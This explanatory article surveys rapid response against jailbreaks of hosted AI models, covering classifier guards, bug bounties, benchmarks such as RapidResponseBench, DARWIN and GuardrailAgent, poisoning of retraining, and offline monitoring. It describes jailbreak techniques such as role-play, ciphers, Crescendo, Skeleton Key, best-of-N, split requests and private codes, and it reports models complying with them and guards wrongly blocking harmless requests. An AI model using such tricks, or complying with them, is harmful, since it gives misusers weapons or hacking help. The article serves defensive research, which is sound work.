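# Rapid response and misuse threat intelligence for hosted AI models

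## What is rapid response, and what is it an alternative to?

Rapid response is a way of limiting the misuse of AI models. The company that runs a model watches for new tricks that get around its safeguards and changes the safeguards soon after finding each one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed the approach in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to static robustness, which aims to release a system that resists every attack and needs no changes afterwards.

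Both approaches address the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can provide a good deal of information about chemistry, biology and computer security, and without safeguards they will explain a laboratory procedure to a poisoner as readily as to a student. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, but some users look for ways around the refusals.

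### Jailbreaks, guards and scores

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it or set it up to refuse. In *Explained*, Kumari describes common kinds, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules, or hiding the request in coded language or a translation. Crescendo, a method that Microsoft researchers described in 2024, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one over several exchanges.

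Most jailbreaks matter little, because one rude joke or one chemical formula does not make anybody dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why safety teams worry instead about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly any harmful request in a domain. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon must complete many steps, needs a detailed answer at each one, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak therefore gives that person much help only if it works reliably across many questions.

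The main technical defence today is the classifier guard, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built theirs from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the guard should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. To train the guard, a language model writes example questions and answers of both kinds, and software translates, paraphrases and disguises them. One classifier checks the user's input. A second scores the answer as it streams out, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and stops it when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful answers through but also blocks more harmless ones, such as answers to chemistry students.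 A version that Sharma and colleagues tuned for everyday use raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

Researchers usually score a defence by its attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that rate was 86% for a Claude model with no guard and 4.4% with the first generation of guards. Such a rate applies to the attacks tested, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker fails and tries something else. It also depends on how researchers judge which answers are harmful. To judge harmfulness, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a marking scheme for each question and compared the answers with those of an unguarded model.

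People also argue about that judgement in public. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of a jailbreak. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first version of a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

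### The record of static robustness

Peng and colleagues argued against static robustness in November 2024, drawing on the history of computer vision. Researchers in that field had long known that small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a program mislabel it. They looked for defences for a decade and published thousands of papers, but older attacks kept breaking new defences once somebody tuned the attacks properly. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who studies such attacks, described the decade's result as "limited progress".

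Language models seemed likely to repeat this. Representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal workings so that it cannot complete a harmful answer, was among the best defences of 2024, and attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues asked how anyone could safely deploy a highly capable model if nobody could build a system that withstands persistent attackers.

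The analogy with vision was never exact. Much of the vision research gave the attacker a full copy of the model and unlimited attempts, whereas someone attacking Claude or ChatGPT sends requests through an account and cannot inspect the safeguards. Still, the argument was a fair description of language models in 2024.

That description needs correcting for 2026, mostly because of classifier guards. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break their first prototype, offering up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic deployed guards of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes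 a gap in coverage that lasted until April 2026, citing the company's own risk report.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later counted 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design. A break was serious if the model answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail it would give without safeguards. Four of the 13 covered all eight questions. Some attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden request across innocent text. Others had the model answer in a private code, such as one that renamed chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer.

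The redesigned guard reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save compute, a very small classifier first scans the protected model's internal signals and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full guard. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions.

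These are the best published results for any such system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but they rest on small counts. At the old failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious breaks, so seeing only one could be partly luck. Pooling the paper's three newer designs gives 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, roughly half the old rate, which is firmer evidence of a real improvement. According to a footnote, however, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so bounty hunters do not seem to be the strongest attackers a guard will face.

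Outside testers report similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, attacked two systems released six months apart. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), breaking the first took ten minutes of expert time with a known attack, while breaking the second took over seven hours and a new attack. That is about forty times as long, but still less than a working day, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By May, its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

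The strength of defences also varies widely between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested, under identical conditions, whether four leading models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts to break them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. AISI had earlier found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance depends on how much work the developer puts into defending the model.

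The developers with the strongest defences do not claim to have reached static robustness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model itself still does not refuse about one request in twelve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness against jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model. The premise of the 2024 argument therefore still holds, although its example is out of date. Jailbreaking a well-defended system now takes more skill and time than copying a clever prompt from the internet, but skilled people still succeed, so companies need a plan for responding when they do.

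### The proposal, step by step

Rapid response is that plan. In full it has five steps.

1. The company notices a new jailbreak in use. Peng and colleagues assume that it cannot always catch a harmful answer as the words stream out, since careful checks are slow and some need a human reader, but that it can find the answer afterwards. Outsiders can help by reporting jailbreaks, for instance through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the flaws they find.
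2. It generalises from what it has seen. Blocking one prompt achieves little when the attacker can reword it, so the company has a language model write many variants that keep the trick and change the harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation.
3. It fixes the safeguard. Typically this means retraining a classifier guard on the variants, mixed with harmless queries so that the guard does not start turning away ordinary users.
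4. It cuts off the accounts responsible.
5. It publishes what it learned, so that other companies, governments and likely targets can look out for the same thing.

The window of exposure is the time from the first misuse of a jailbreak until the company blocks the jailbreak or cuts off the account. Rapid response aims to keep this window short, on the assumption that it will open, whereas static robustness aims to prevent it from opening at all.

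The first three steps, which Peng and colleagues wrote about, come from machine learning, where the object of study is the prompt and the problem is getting a guard to recognise similar ones. Cutting off accounts and publishing come from threat intelligence, an older security practice that investigates who is misusing a service, how and for what purpose. Its object of study is the threat actor, the person or group behind the activity. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in early 2024, months before the rapid response paper. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) looks back on two years of these reports and notes that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and do not always use just one AI model. A single company therefore sees only part of most operations, which is the practical argument for publishing.

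Rapid response and threat intelligence work best together, because retraining the guard leaves the person who wanted the harmful answer with an account and free to try another trick, while banning the account does not stop others from using the same trick. A risk report from Anthropic lists the two together among the company's measures for its more dangerous models, along with real-time guards, offline monitoring and a bug bounty.

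Peng and colleagues set out the conditions their proposal depends on. The company has to find jailbreaks early, ideally because well-meaning people stumble on the same tricks as malicious ones. It has to be able to build, test and release a fix quickly. A single bad answer must not be enough to cause a disaster, because the company would then have no time to respond. They also warn that attackers who know how the response works may design attacks around it. They built a benchmark to measure how well the adapted guards perform.

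### Why the provider has to host the model

Nearly all of this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it only by sending requests there. The provider can keep the conversations for later analysis, put a new guard in front of the model overnight and close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run the model on their own machines, so its developer has no conversations to watch or accounts to close. Users can leave out any improved guard the developer publishes, and copies of the old model keep working after an improved one is released. AISI adds that basic techniques strip out a model's trained refusals cheaply, so an attacker with the parameters may not need a jailbreak at all.

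Fine-tuning and theft fall between the hosted and open-weight cases. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own data, and AISI warns that such access may open weaknesses that are hard to close. Anyone who stole a hosted model's parameters would in effect have an open-weight model. For that reason, Anthropic introduced its guards in May 2025 together with new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The parameter files are so large that copying them under these limits should take long enough for the company to notice.

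Developers of open-weight models can rely only on measures taken before release, which means static robustness or something like it. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while it still learns harmless ones, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice. Open-weight models also limit how much rapid response can reduce misuse overall, because it protects only one provider's model and the cost of building another with the same abilities has historically fallen fast. According to AISI, strong safeguards on the leading hosted models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread, which gives others time to prepare.

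### Combining the two

In practice, no large provider has had to choose between rapid response and building stronger defences in advance. When Anthropic introduced its guards, it described three lines of work: making the system harder to jailbreak, detecting the jailbreaks that still happen, and improving the defences with synthetic variants of those jailbreaks. The third is nearly identical to the 2024 proposal. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra with trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and by disrupting threat actors. It also runs a 24-hour rapid-response programme for new findings.

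Combining the two approaches makes sense because each makes the other easier. A guard that takes an expert seven hours to beat leaves a response team with fewer jailbreaks to chase than one that takes ten minutes. Old jailbreaks, in turn, make good tests for new models, and OpenAI checks that Astra still resists those from its earlier rounds of testing. The classifier guards are also less static than they seem. They use written rules partly so that developers can revise them as threats change, and Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system because people had broken it. That redesign was slow, taking about a year from the first paper to the second.

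A company's confidence in its rapid response also affects its ordinary users. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, because a wide margin leaves fewer gaps for an attacker to find. The classifiers therefore block some programmers' innocent questions. A company confident of closing a gap within hours could presumably use a narrower margin, but one that expects to take weeks probably should not.

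## Can a safeguard learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples?

A safeguard can learn to block new jailbreaks from a few examples when they closely resemble those examples. Peng and colleagues gave a guard one successful jailbreak of each of six kinds and retrained it. Afterwards, nearly all further jailbreaks of those kinds failed, as did most altered versions. Later researchers have looked for more efficient ways to learn from examples, and have tested guards on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak and against attackers who try to get round the defence. Their results are less encouraging.

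### How RapidResponseBench works

RapidResponseBench, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built, imitates a company that has just found a new jailbreak in use. The defence receives a few successful jailbreaks, adapts to them, and then faces new attempts. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, none of which requires access to the model's parameters:

- PAIR, in which an attacking language model rewrites a request until the target complies
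- ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task, such as completing a piece of code
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying
- Crescendo, which approaches the forbidden question gradually
- Cipher, which puts the request in code

Each strategy has three sets of attacks. The defence learns from the first set. The second uses the same strategy on different harmful requests. The third contains variants of the strategy that the defence never sees while adapting, such as a different code for Cipher or a different covering task for ReNeLLM. These variants simulate attackers altering a trick after a company has blocked it. Each set covers 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and no request appears in more than one set, so a defence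 cannot do well by memorising topics.

The attacks targeted OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, screened the prompts to all three. It checks only the prompt, not the answer, so a provider can stream the answer to the user without delaying it for inspection. Another language model judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

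The guard blocked every many-shot jailbreak at first. Peng and colleagues got past it by exploiting its tendency, as a language model, to follow instructions in the text it checks. Even then, many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so they left that combination out.

A defence that blocks everything would score perfectly on attacks, so the benchmark also measures how often a defence refuses harmless requests. These requests are real queries that people sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat dataset after automatic filters removed inappropriate content.

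### Proliferation and the five methods

One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues generated more through jailbreak proliferation. For each strategy, the language model Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts to write a variant of the observed jailbreak, summarising its trick before each attempt. Proliferation stays close to a known trick, unlike automated red-teaming, in which a model searches for new ones.

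One variant was supposed to be a Skeleton Key prompt asking how to make a bomb, but the model wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device for a community. Peng and colleagues write that such failures were common, so the defences had to learn from training data in which some examples labelled as jailbreaks were harmless.

The researchers compared five ways of using the example jailbreaks and their variants. All five also used harmless prompts, so that the defence could contrast them with the jailbreaks.

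| Method | What it builds from the examples | What happens to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes text patterns, with up to five attempts at each, that match the jailbreak and avoid known harmless prompts | The system blocks the prompt if any pattern matches |
| Guard fine-tuning | Further training adapts Llama Guard 2 to jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts | The retrained guard classifies it |
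| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical classifier learns from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means | The classifier scores the prompt's embedding |
| Few-shot guard | A store holds the jailbreaks and their variants | The guard reads the prompt alongside the five most similar stored examples |
| Defensive suffix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes short reminders that stop a jailbreak without causing refusals of a similar harmless prompt | The system adds a reminder written for a similar jailbreak |

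The fine-tuning job was small. It used about 5,000 or 6,000 jailbreaks, depending on the target model, and the same number of harmless prompts. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and made one pass through the data.

### Results from one example per strategy

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the strategies it had seen and 93.6% on the variants. Peng and colleagues also report these results as reductions by factors "greater than 240" and "greater than 15". The two forms agree, because cutting the success rate by a fraction r reduces it by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), which is 250 for the seen strategies and 15.6 for the variants. The gap between 250 and 240 comes from rounding, since a cut of 99.58% also rounds to 99.6%.

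The 240-fold reduction for seen strategies is imprecise because so few attacks succeeded afterward. The test had about 1,700 attempts (six strategies, three models and 100 requests each, less the omitted pairing), so even if all of them had succeeded before, only about seven would have succeeded after. A few more or fewer successes would change the factor greatly, so it is safer to say that almost nothing got through. The 15-fold reduction for variants is based on more successful attacks, and it is a better guide to what a company might see because attackers rarely repeat themselves exactly.

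Regular expressions also cut attacks on the seen strategies more than fifteenfold after one example, but they were much less effective on the variants. This would be expected, since they match wording, and an attacker can change the wording but keep the same strategy. The embedding classifier weakened in the same way. The few-shot guard held up better, and the defensive suffix sometimes did better on variants than on the originals. All five methods reduced attacks on the variants, and most improved with more examples.

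To test how much proliferation itself contributes, Peng and colleagues kept one observed jailbreak per strategy and varied the number of attempted variants from zero to 1,000. The fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks with no variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted, averaged over both test sets. The researchers repeated existing examples whenever there were too few variants, so the guard always trained on the same amount of data. Regular expressions and the embedding classifier let through about half as many attacks with 1,000 attempted variants as with none. With no variants, the defensive suffix let through fewer attacks than fine-tuning or regular expressions, but adding variants barely improved it.

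Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than writing more of them. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut successful attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones, and it made little difference to the other methods. They suggest that the results may depend on how varied a model's output is and how readily it agrees to write jailbreaks, since these models also have safety training. For a company, the practical lesson is to generate a great many variants and worry less about which model writes them.

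### What the benchmark leaves open

Peng and colleagues devised the variants themselves and finalised them before the defences adapted. A real attacker keeps changing a failed attack until it works. The 93.6% figure therefore measures resistance to a reasonable guess at what attackers would do next, and someone searching for gaps would presumably find more.

The models are also old, with Mistral-7B dating from 2023 and the others from 2024. GPT-4o is the only large commercial model among them. Llama Guard 2 was much weaker at the start than the guards that protect leading models in 2026, and a weak guard is easier to improve. Developers now train their guards in advance on disguised and translated requests, so the jailbreaks that still get through are likely to be harder to learn from. Extra examples may not help block some of them at all. Anthropic's researchers, for example, responded to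 the private-code jailbreaks of Claude by redesigning the guard. The benchmark keeps each defence's design fixed, so it cannot show how often a company will need to redesign its guard.

The benchmark also gives every defence examples of jailbreaks that are known to have worked. In practice, the company must first find these jailbreaks after they happen, using detectors that lose accuracy as real traffic changes.

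Finally, the defences learned all six strategies at once, whereas a company would patch its guard repeatedly, perhaps for years. Each round of training can erode what the guard learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

### Storing examples instead of retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, propose a defence that needs no retraining, to avoid the cost of repeated training and the risk of forgetting. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned only the guard, and one guard can protect several models. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe that method as fine-tuning the language model, so their warning that a company might need to retrain a separate copy for every use is overstated. Their worry about forgetting still applies, because a guard can forget too.

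Safety Context Retrieval keeps a pool of harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply. The pool starts with 50,000 ordinary examples. When the company identifies a new jailbreak, it adds disguised requests of that kind, each with a refusal written by a model. For every new prompt, the system finds the most similar entries in the pool and places them before the prompt to show the model how to handle such a request. Unlike the few-shot guard in the earlier benchmark, this method gives the examples to the model that answers the user.

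Chen and colleagues reused the benchmark's data for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM and added a jailbreak that translates requests into another language. They put 100 examples of each in the pool and tested 100 new attempts on three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They compared retrieval with a standing safety reminder and a fixed set of example refusals, neither of which changes when a new attack appears. The table gives average attack success rates.

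| Jailbreak | No defence | Standing reminder | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Retrieval beat both fixed defences on every attack, which supports the central idea of rapid response, that examples of the actual jailbreak help more than general advice. But one in five Skeleton Key attempts still worked, even with 100 examples rather than one. These results can't be compared directly with those of the fine-tuned guard, because Chen and colleagues had no guard and relied on small models to refuse.

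Their other measurements suggest that the defence fell short because some models complied even when they were given examples of the attack they faced. In a separate test, the search step found the right kind of example almost every time for Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM once the pool held 8 to 16 of them, even among 50,000 other entries. Yet Skeleton Key's success rate fell only from 42.9% to 32.6% on the Qwen model, compared with a fall from 52.0% to 10.2% on Llama.

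Retrieval also adds overhead to every request, including harmless ones. In one test GPU memory rose from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes and running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, partly because the model had longer prompts to read. Chen and colleagues call the overhead manageable, and it would be proportionally smaller for a very large model than for the small ones they used. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge changed little on average, although Llama's coding score fell from 61.6% to 57.3% and Qwen's rose from 67.1% to 78.7%. The work is at an early stage, and Chen and colleagues presented it as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

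*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is a second system that stores examples, and it also tries to collect them without human help. It puts one language-model agent in front of the protected model to check prompts and another behind it to check answers. The agents consult three stores, which held about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking, and about 900 answers that jailbreaks had produced. When the answer-checker catches something the prompt-checker missed, the system stores the prompt as a new example, much as rapid response is meant to do. It can also collect newly published jailbreaks and papers from the web.

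In tests on ChatGLM3-6B, an old open-weight model that Chang and colleagues chose because its own safeguards are weak, the prompt-checker detected 93.1% of jailbreaks, and both checkers together detected 93.9%. The best competing guard they tested detected 72.0%. However, the stores already covered several of the attack families in the test. For example, they contained PAIR prompts and a summary of the paper that introduced PAIR. Much of the 93.1% therefore comes from recognizing known tricks, which is useful but doesn't show that the checker can learn new ones.

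In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues tested learning more directly by emptying the prompt-checker's knowledge, cutting off outside sources and letting it learn only from the misses that the answer-checker reported. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. After a few examples, it detected almost all attacks that reuse a fixed template. PAIR and TAP, a related method that also rewrites each prompt by trial and error, remained much harder to detect because their prompts have less in common with one another.

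The answer-checker is the weakest part of the system. Among prompts shown to have produced harmful answers, the prompt-checker missed 13.7%, and the answer-checker caught only 15.9% of those misses. If the same held in use, about five in six misses would never reach the store, so the system could not learn from them. These jailbreaks are also likely to be the most important ones to learn from.

### Jailbreaks of a different kind

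So far the examples and the test attacks have mostly come from the same families. A company would also want its safeguard, after learning from many known jailbreaks, to have some resistance to an entirely new kind.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that pairs a guard with an automated attacker. The attacker gathers jailbreak strategies from public sources, produces variations and keeps those that work. Its pool grew from 50 strategies to 200 during the experiment. The guard began as Qwen3Guard, an existing open-weight guard, and trained for 20 rounds on 500 examples at a time, while the attacker kept looking for prompts that the guard's current version misclassified.

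To measure resistance to new tricks, Qi and colleagues grouped attacks into families by how the trick works, so that a reworded old trick did not count as new, and kept some families out of all stages of training. They then applied 30 strategies from the reserved families to 100 harmful requests. The version of the guard saved when the pool held 50 strategies let through 54% of these attacks, and the version saved at 200 strategies let through 26%.

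The improvement came from continued exposure to new strategies. A guard trained against a fixed pool of 50 strategies let through 49% of attacks. The figure was 38% when the pool grew but the attacker did not use feedback from the current guard to choose and refine its strategies. Training on known strategies therefore helps against new ones, but a guard trained against 200 strategies still missed about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks. These percentages include every prompt that kept its harmful purpose and got past the guard, whether or not a model would have answered it, so they are not comparable with the success rates in the 2024 benchmark.

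DARWIN also trains its guard on attacks generated in a laboratory, whereas rapid response uses attacks observed on a deployed system. A company could combine the two by training broadly against an automated attacker before release, then using observed jailbreaks to fix what that training missed. Peng and colleagues had suggested combining proliferation with stronger automated red-teaming for much the same reason, and they expected the greatest benefit on unfamiliar variants.

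On nine public collections of harmful prompts, the final DARWIN guard caught an average of 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for the guard it started from and 89.0% for the best competitor. Those collections contain fixed prompts, which can give a misleading picture of security, as Qi and colleagues' own attack results show.

### What adaptation costs ordinary users

Each new example makes a guard more likely to block prompts, so a defence can look effective simply because it has become stricter. To control for this, Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold of their fine-tuned guard after training so that the system refused as many prompts as before. All five methods increased refusals on WildChat, but fine-tuning did so only slightly.

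That measurement probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is. The harmless prompts in the training data and the prompts in the refusal test both came from WildChat, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Meta had most likely not trained Llama Guard 2 on WildChat, so part of the apparent gain may come from the guard adapting to that collection. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, so the queries a stricter guard is most likely to block by mistake, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, may be rare in it.

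Qi and colleagues chose a training mix meant to stop the guard from treating a strange format as proof of bad intent. In each round, only a tenth of the 500 examples were harmful, and half of the harmless ones were disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. This reduced over-blocking considerably but did not eliminate it. The guard allowed 80.0% of JBB-Benign, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 59.0% when trained without the disguised harmless prompts and 25.0% when trained without any harmless prompts. Those two versions caught more harmful prompts, but a guard can do that by blocking indiscriminately. Any rapid-response team that trains on jailbreaks alone should expect its guard to block many harmless requests too.

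GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts that Chang and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. On a service handling a million harmless prompts a day, that rate would mean 16,000 wrongly flagged prompts a day. One of the flagged prompts asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The system had matched it with a stored "jailbreak" that, as printed in the paper, also asks for a travel itinerary. The collection seems to contain harmless prompts mislabelled as jailbreaks, and a defence that gathers its own examples from the web imports such errors. GuardrailAgent is also slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds to check the prompt and another 3.6 to check the answer.

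### Attackers who know the defence

Of these four projects, only DARWIN and GuardrailAgent included tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. Peng and colleagues left that question to further research. Chen and colleagues tried PAIR and TAP, which refine their prompts automatically, but none of their main experiments used an attack designed to defeat the retrieval step.

Attackers can get past a safeguard much more often when they adapt to it. Qwen3Guard detected 98.2% of the unmodified prompts in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then gave their automated attacker up to 60 tries per request and let it change its approach after each failure. It got past the same guard on 99.7% of the requests while preserving their harmful purpose.

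Qi and colleagues used the same kind of attacker on their own guard. They saved both at several stages and ran each saved attacker against each saved guard. The attacker from the 150-strategy stage succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage, while later guards resisted earlier attackers better. That pattern favours rapid response over a one-time defence, because a guard that stops learning soon falls behind. But a guard that resists the attacker it trained with can still fail against other attackers. Two other research groups had earlier trained attackers and defenders together, and DARWIN's attacker broke the models they released on 92% to 100% of requests. The only test of DARWIN's guard on unfamiliar families, which ended at 26%, used a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the guard.

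Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent by adding text to jailbreaks to confuse the prompt-checking agent, which lowered its detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9% in the worst case. They also had a language model replace words with synonyms, up to 20 times, until a jailbreak no longer resembled anything in the prompt store. Of 1,440 jailbreaks, 232 got past the store this way, but only 48 also got past the rest of the prompt check, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. Without rewording, 4.9% succeeded, apparently because the rewording also made the jailbreaks less effective.

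The low figure is encouraging, but the test was mild. The rewording targeted one component and stopped once it got past it, whereas a determined attacker would keep going until they got past the whole system. A fairer test would give the attacker feedback from every part of GuardrailAgent and about as many tries as the 60 in the DARWIN experiments.

Attackers can also target the learning process. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), someone who can influence the examples a rapid-response system learns from can make the retrained guard block harmless requests or allow harmful ones. Proliferation makes this worse because it can turn a handful of bad examples into a large part of the training data. A company that retrains automatically on whatever its users send therefore gives attackers some control over its guard. It could have people check the examples and test each new guard before release,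 but both take time, and the model stays exposed in the meantime.

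## How are new jailbreaks noticed once a model is in use?

Companies notice new jailbreaks by searching their own traffic and through reports from outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Each source misses some jailbreaks, because outsiders mostly report those that are public or that somebody pays for, and the company's own search has to find a handful of malicious conversations among millions of harmless ones.

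### Searching the company's own traffic

Inside a company, the main way to notice new jailbreaks is asynchronous monitoring, which analyses conversations after the model has answered. Because no user is waiting, a monitor can use more computing time on each answer than a real-time classifier guard can. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's offline monitors therefore perform better than its real-time guards, although they cannot stop a harmful conversation as it happens. The monitors also show how often the guards fail or block harmless requests, and some of the jailbreaks they catch help improve the guards. Monitoring matters most for vetted organisations allowed to work without some of the guards, because it is one of the few remaining checks.

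Some attacks can be noticed only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request until one gets through. A guard that checks each request separately may block nearly all of them and miss the one that succeeds, but monitoring the whole series can reveal what the user is doing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this example, along with espionage and data-extortion campaigns whose individual requests can look ordinary.

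Monitoring can still miss problems that nobody thought to look for. The gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage that lasted until April 2026 seems to have gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own account. A search for jailbreaks would not have revealed the gap, because users didn't need one to get past classifiers that weren't running.

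### Hearing about jailbreaks from outsiders

For its 2025 bug bounty, Anthropic invited experienced testers, gave them test questions related to its weapons concerns, and offered rewards for universal jailbreaks that got past its safeguards. It hoped people would report jailbreaks they would otherwise keep secret or sell. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a second programme, for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities.

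Bounties bring in only the kinds of jailbreak they pay for. The 2025 programme offered nothing for a jailbreak that worked on a single question or helped only with fraud. Someone who wants the harmful answer also has little reason to report how they got it. Still, a private report is more useful than a public one because it gives the company a head start on attackers. Anthropic's published draft severity scale includes a score for how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak, which is zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and highest if it is already posted online.

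Anthropic said in 2025 that it was working with outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people trade or post. Much of the material on forums is useless. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined JailbreakHub, an earlier collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Only about a third of the collection's 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks turned out to be universal jailbreaks, and many of the rest were long role-play scripts for producing explicit stories. Someone has to sort through this material, and watching forums misses any jailbreak that a group keeps to itself.

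Tips from companies and governments can be serious but hard to act on, because a developer may hear about a jailbreak before it has the prompts needed to reproduce or fix it. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with Amazon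 and the government, and concluded that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it finds significant jailbreaks, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Organisations find it easiest to share warnings about material that stays the same. For instance, OpenAI detects child sexual abuse material using blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. A shared list of jailbreak prompts would go out of date much faster, because attackers can reword the prompts.

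### How quickly a detector goes out of date

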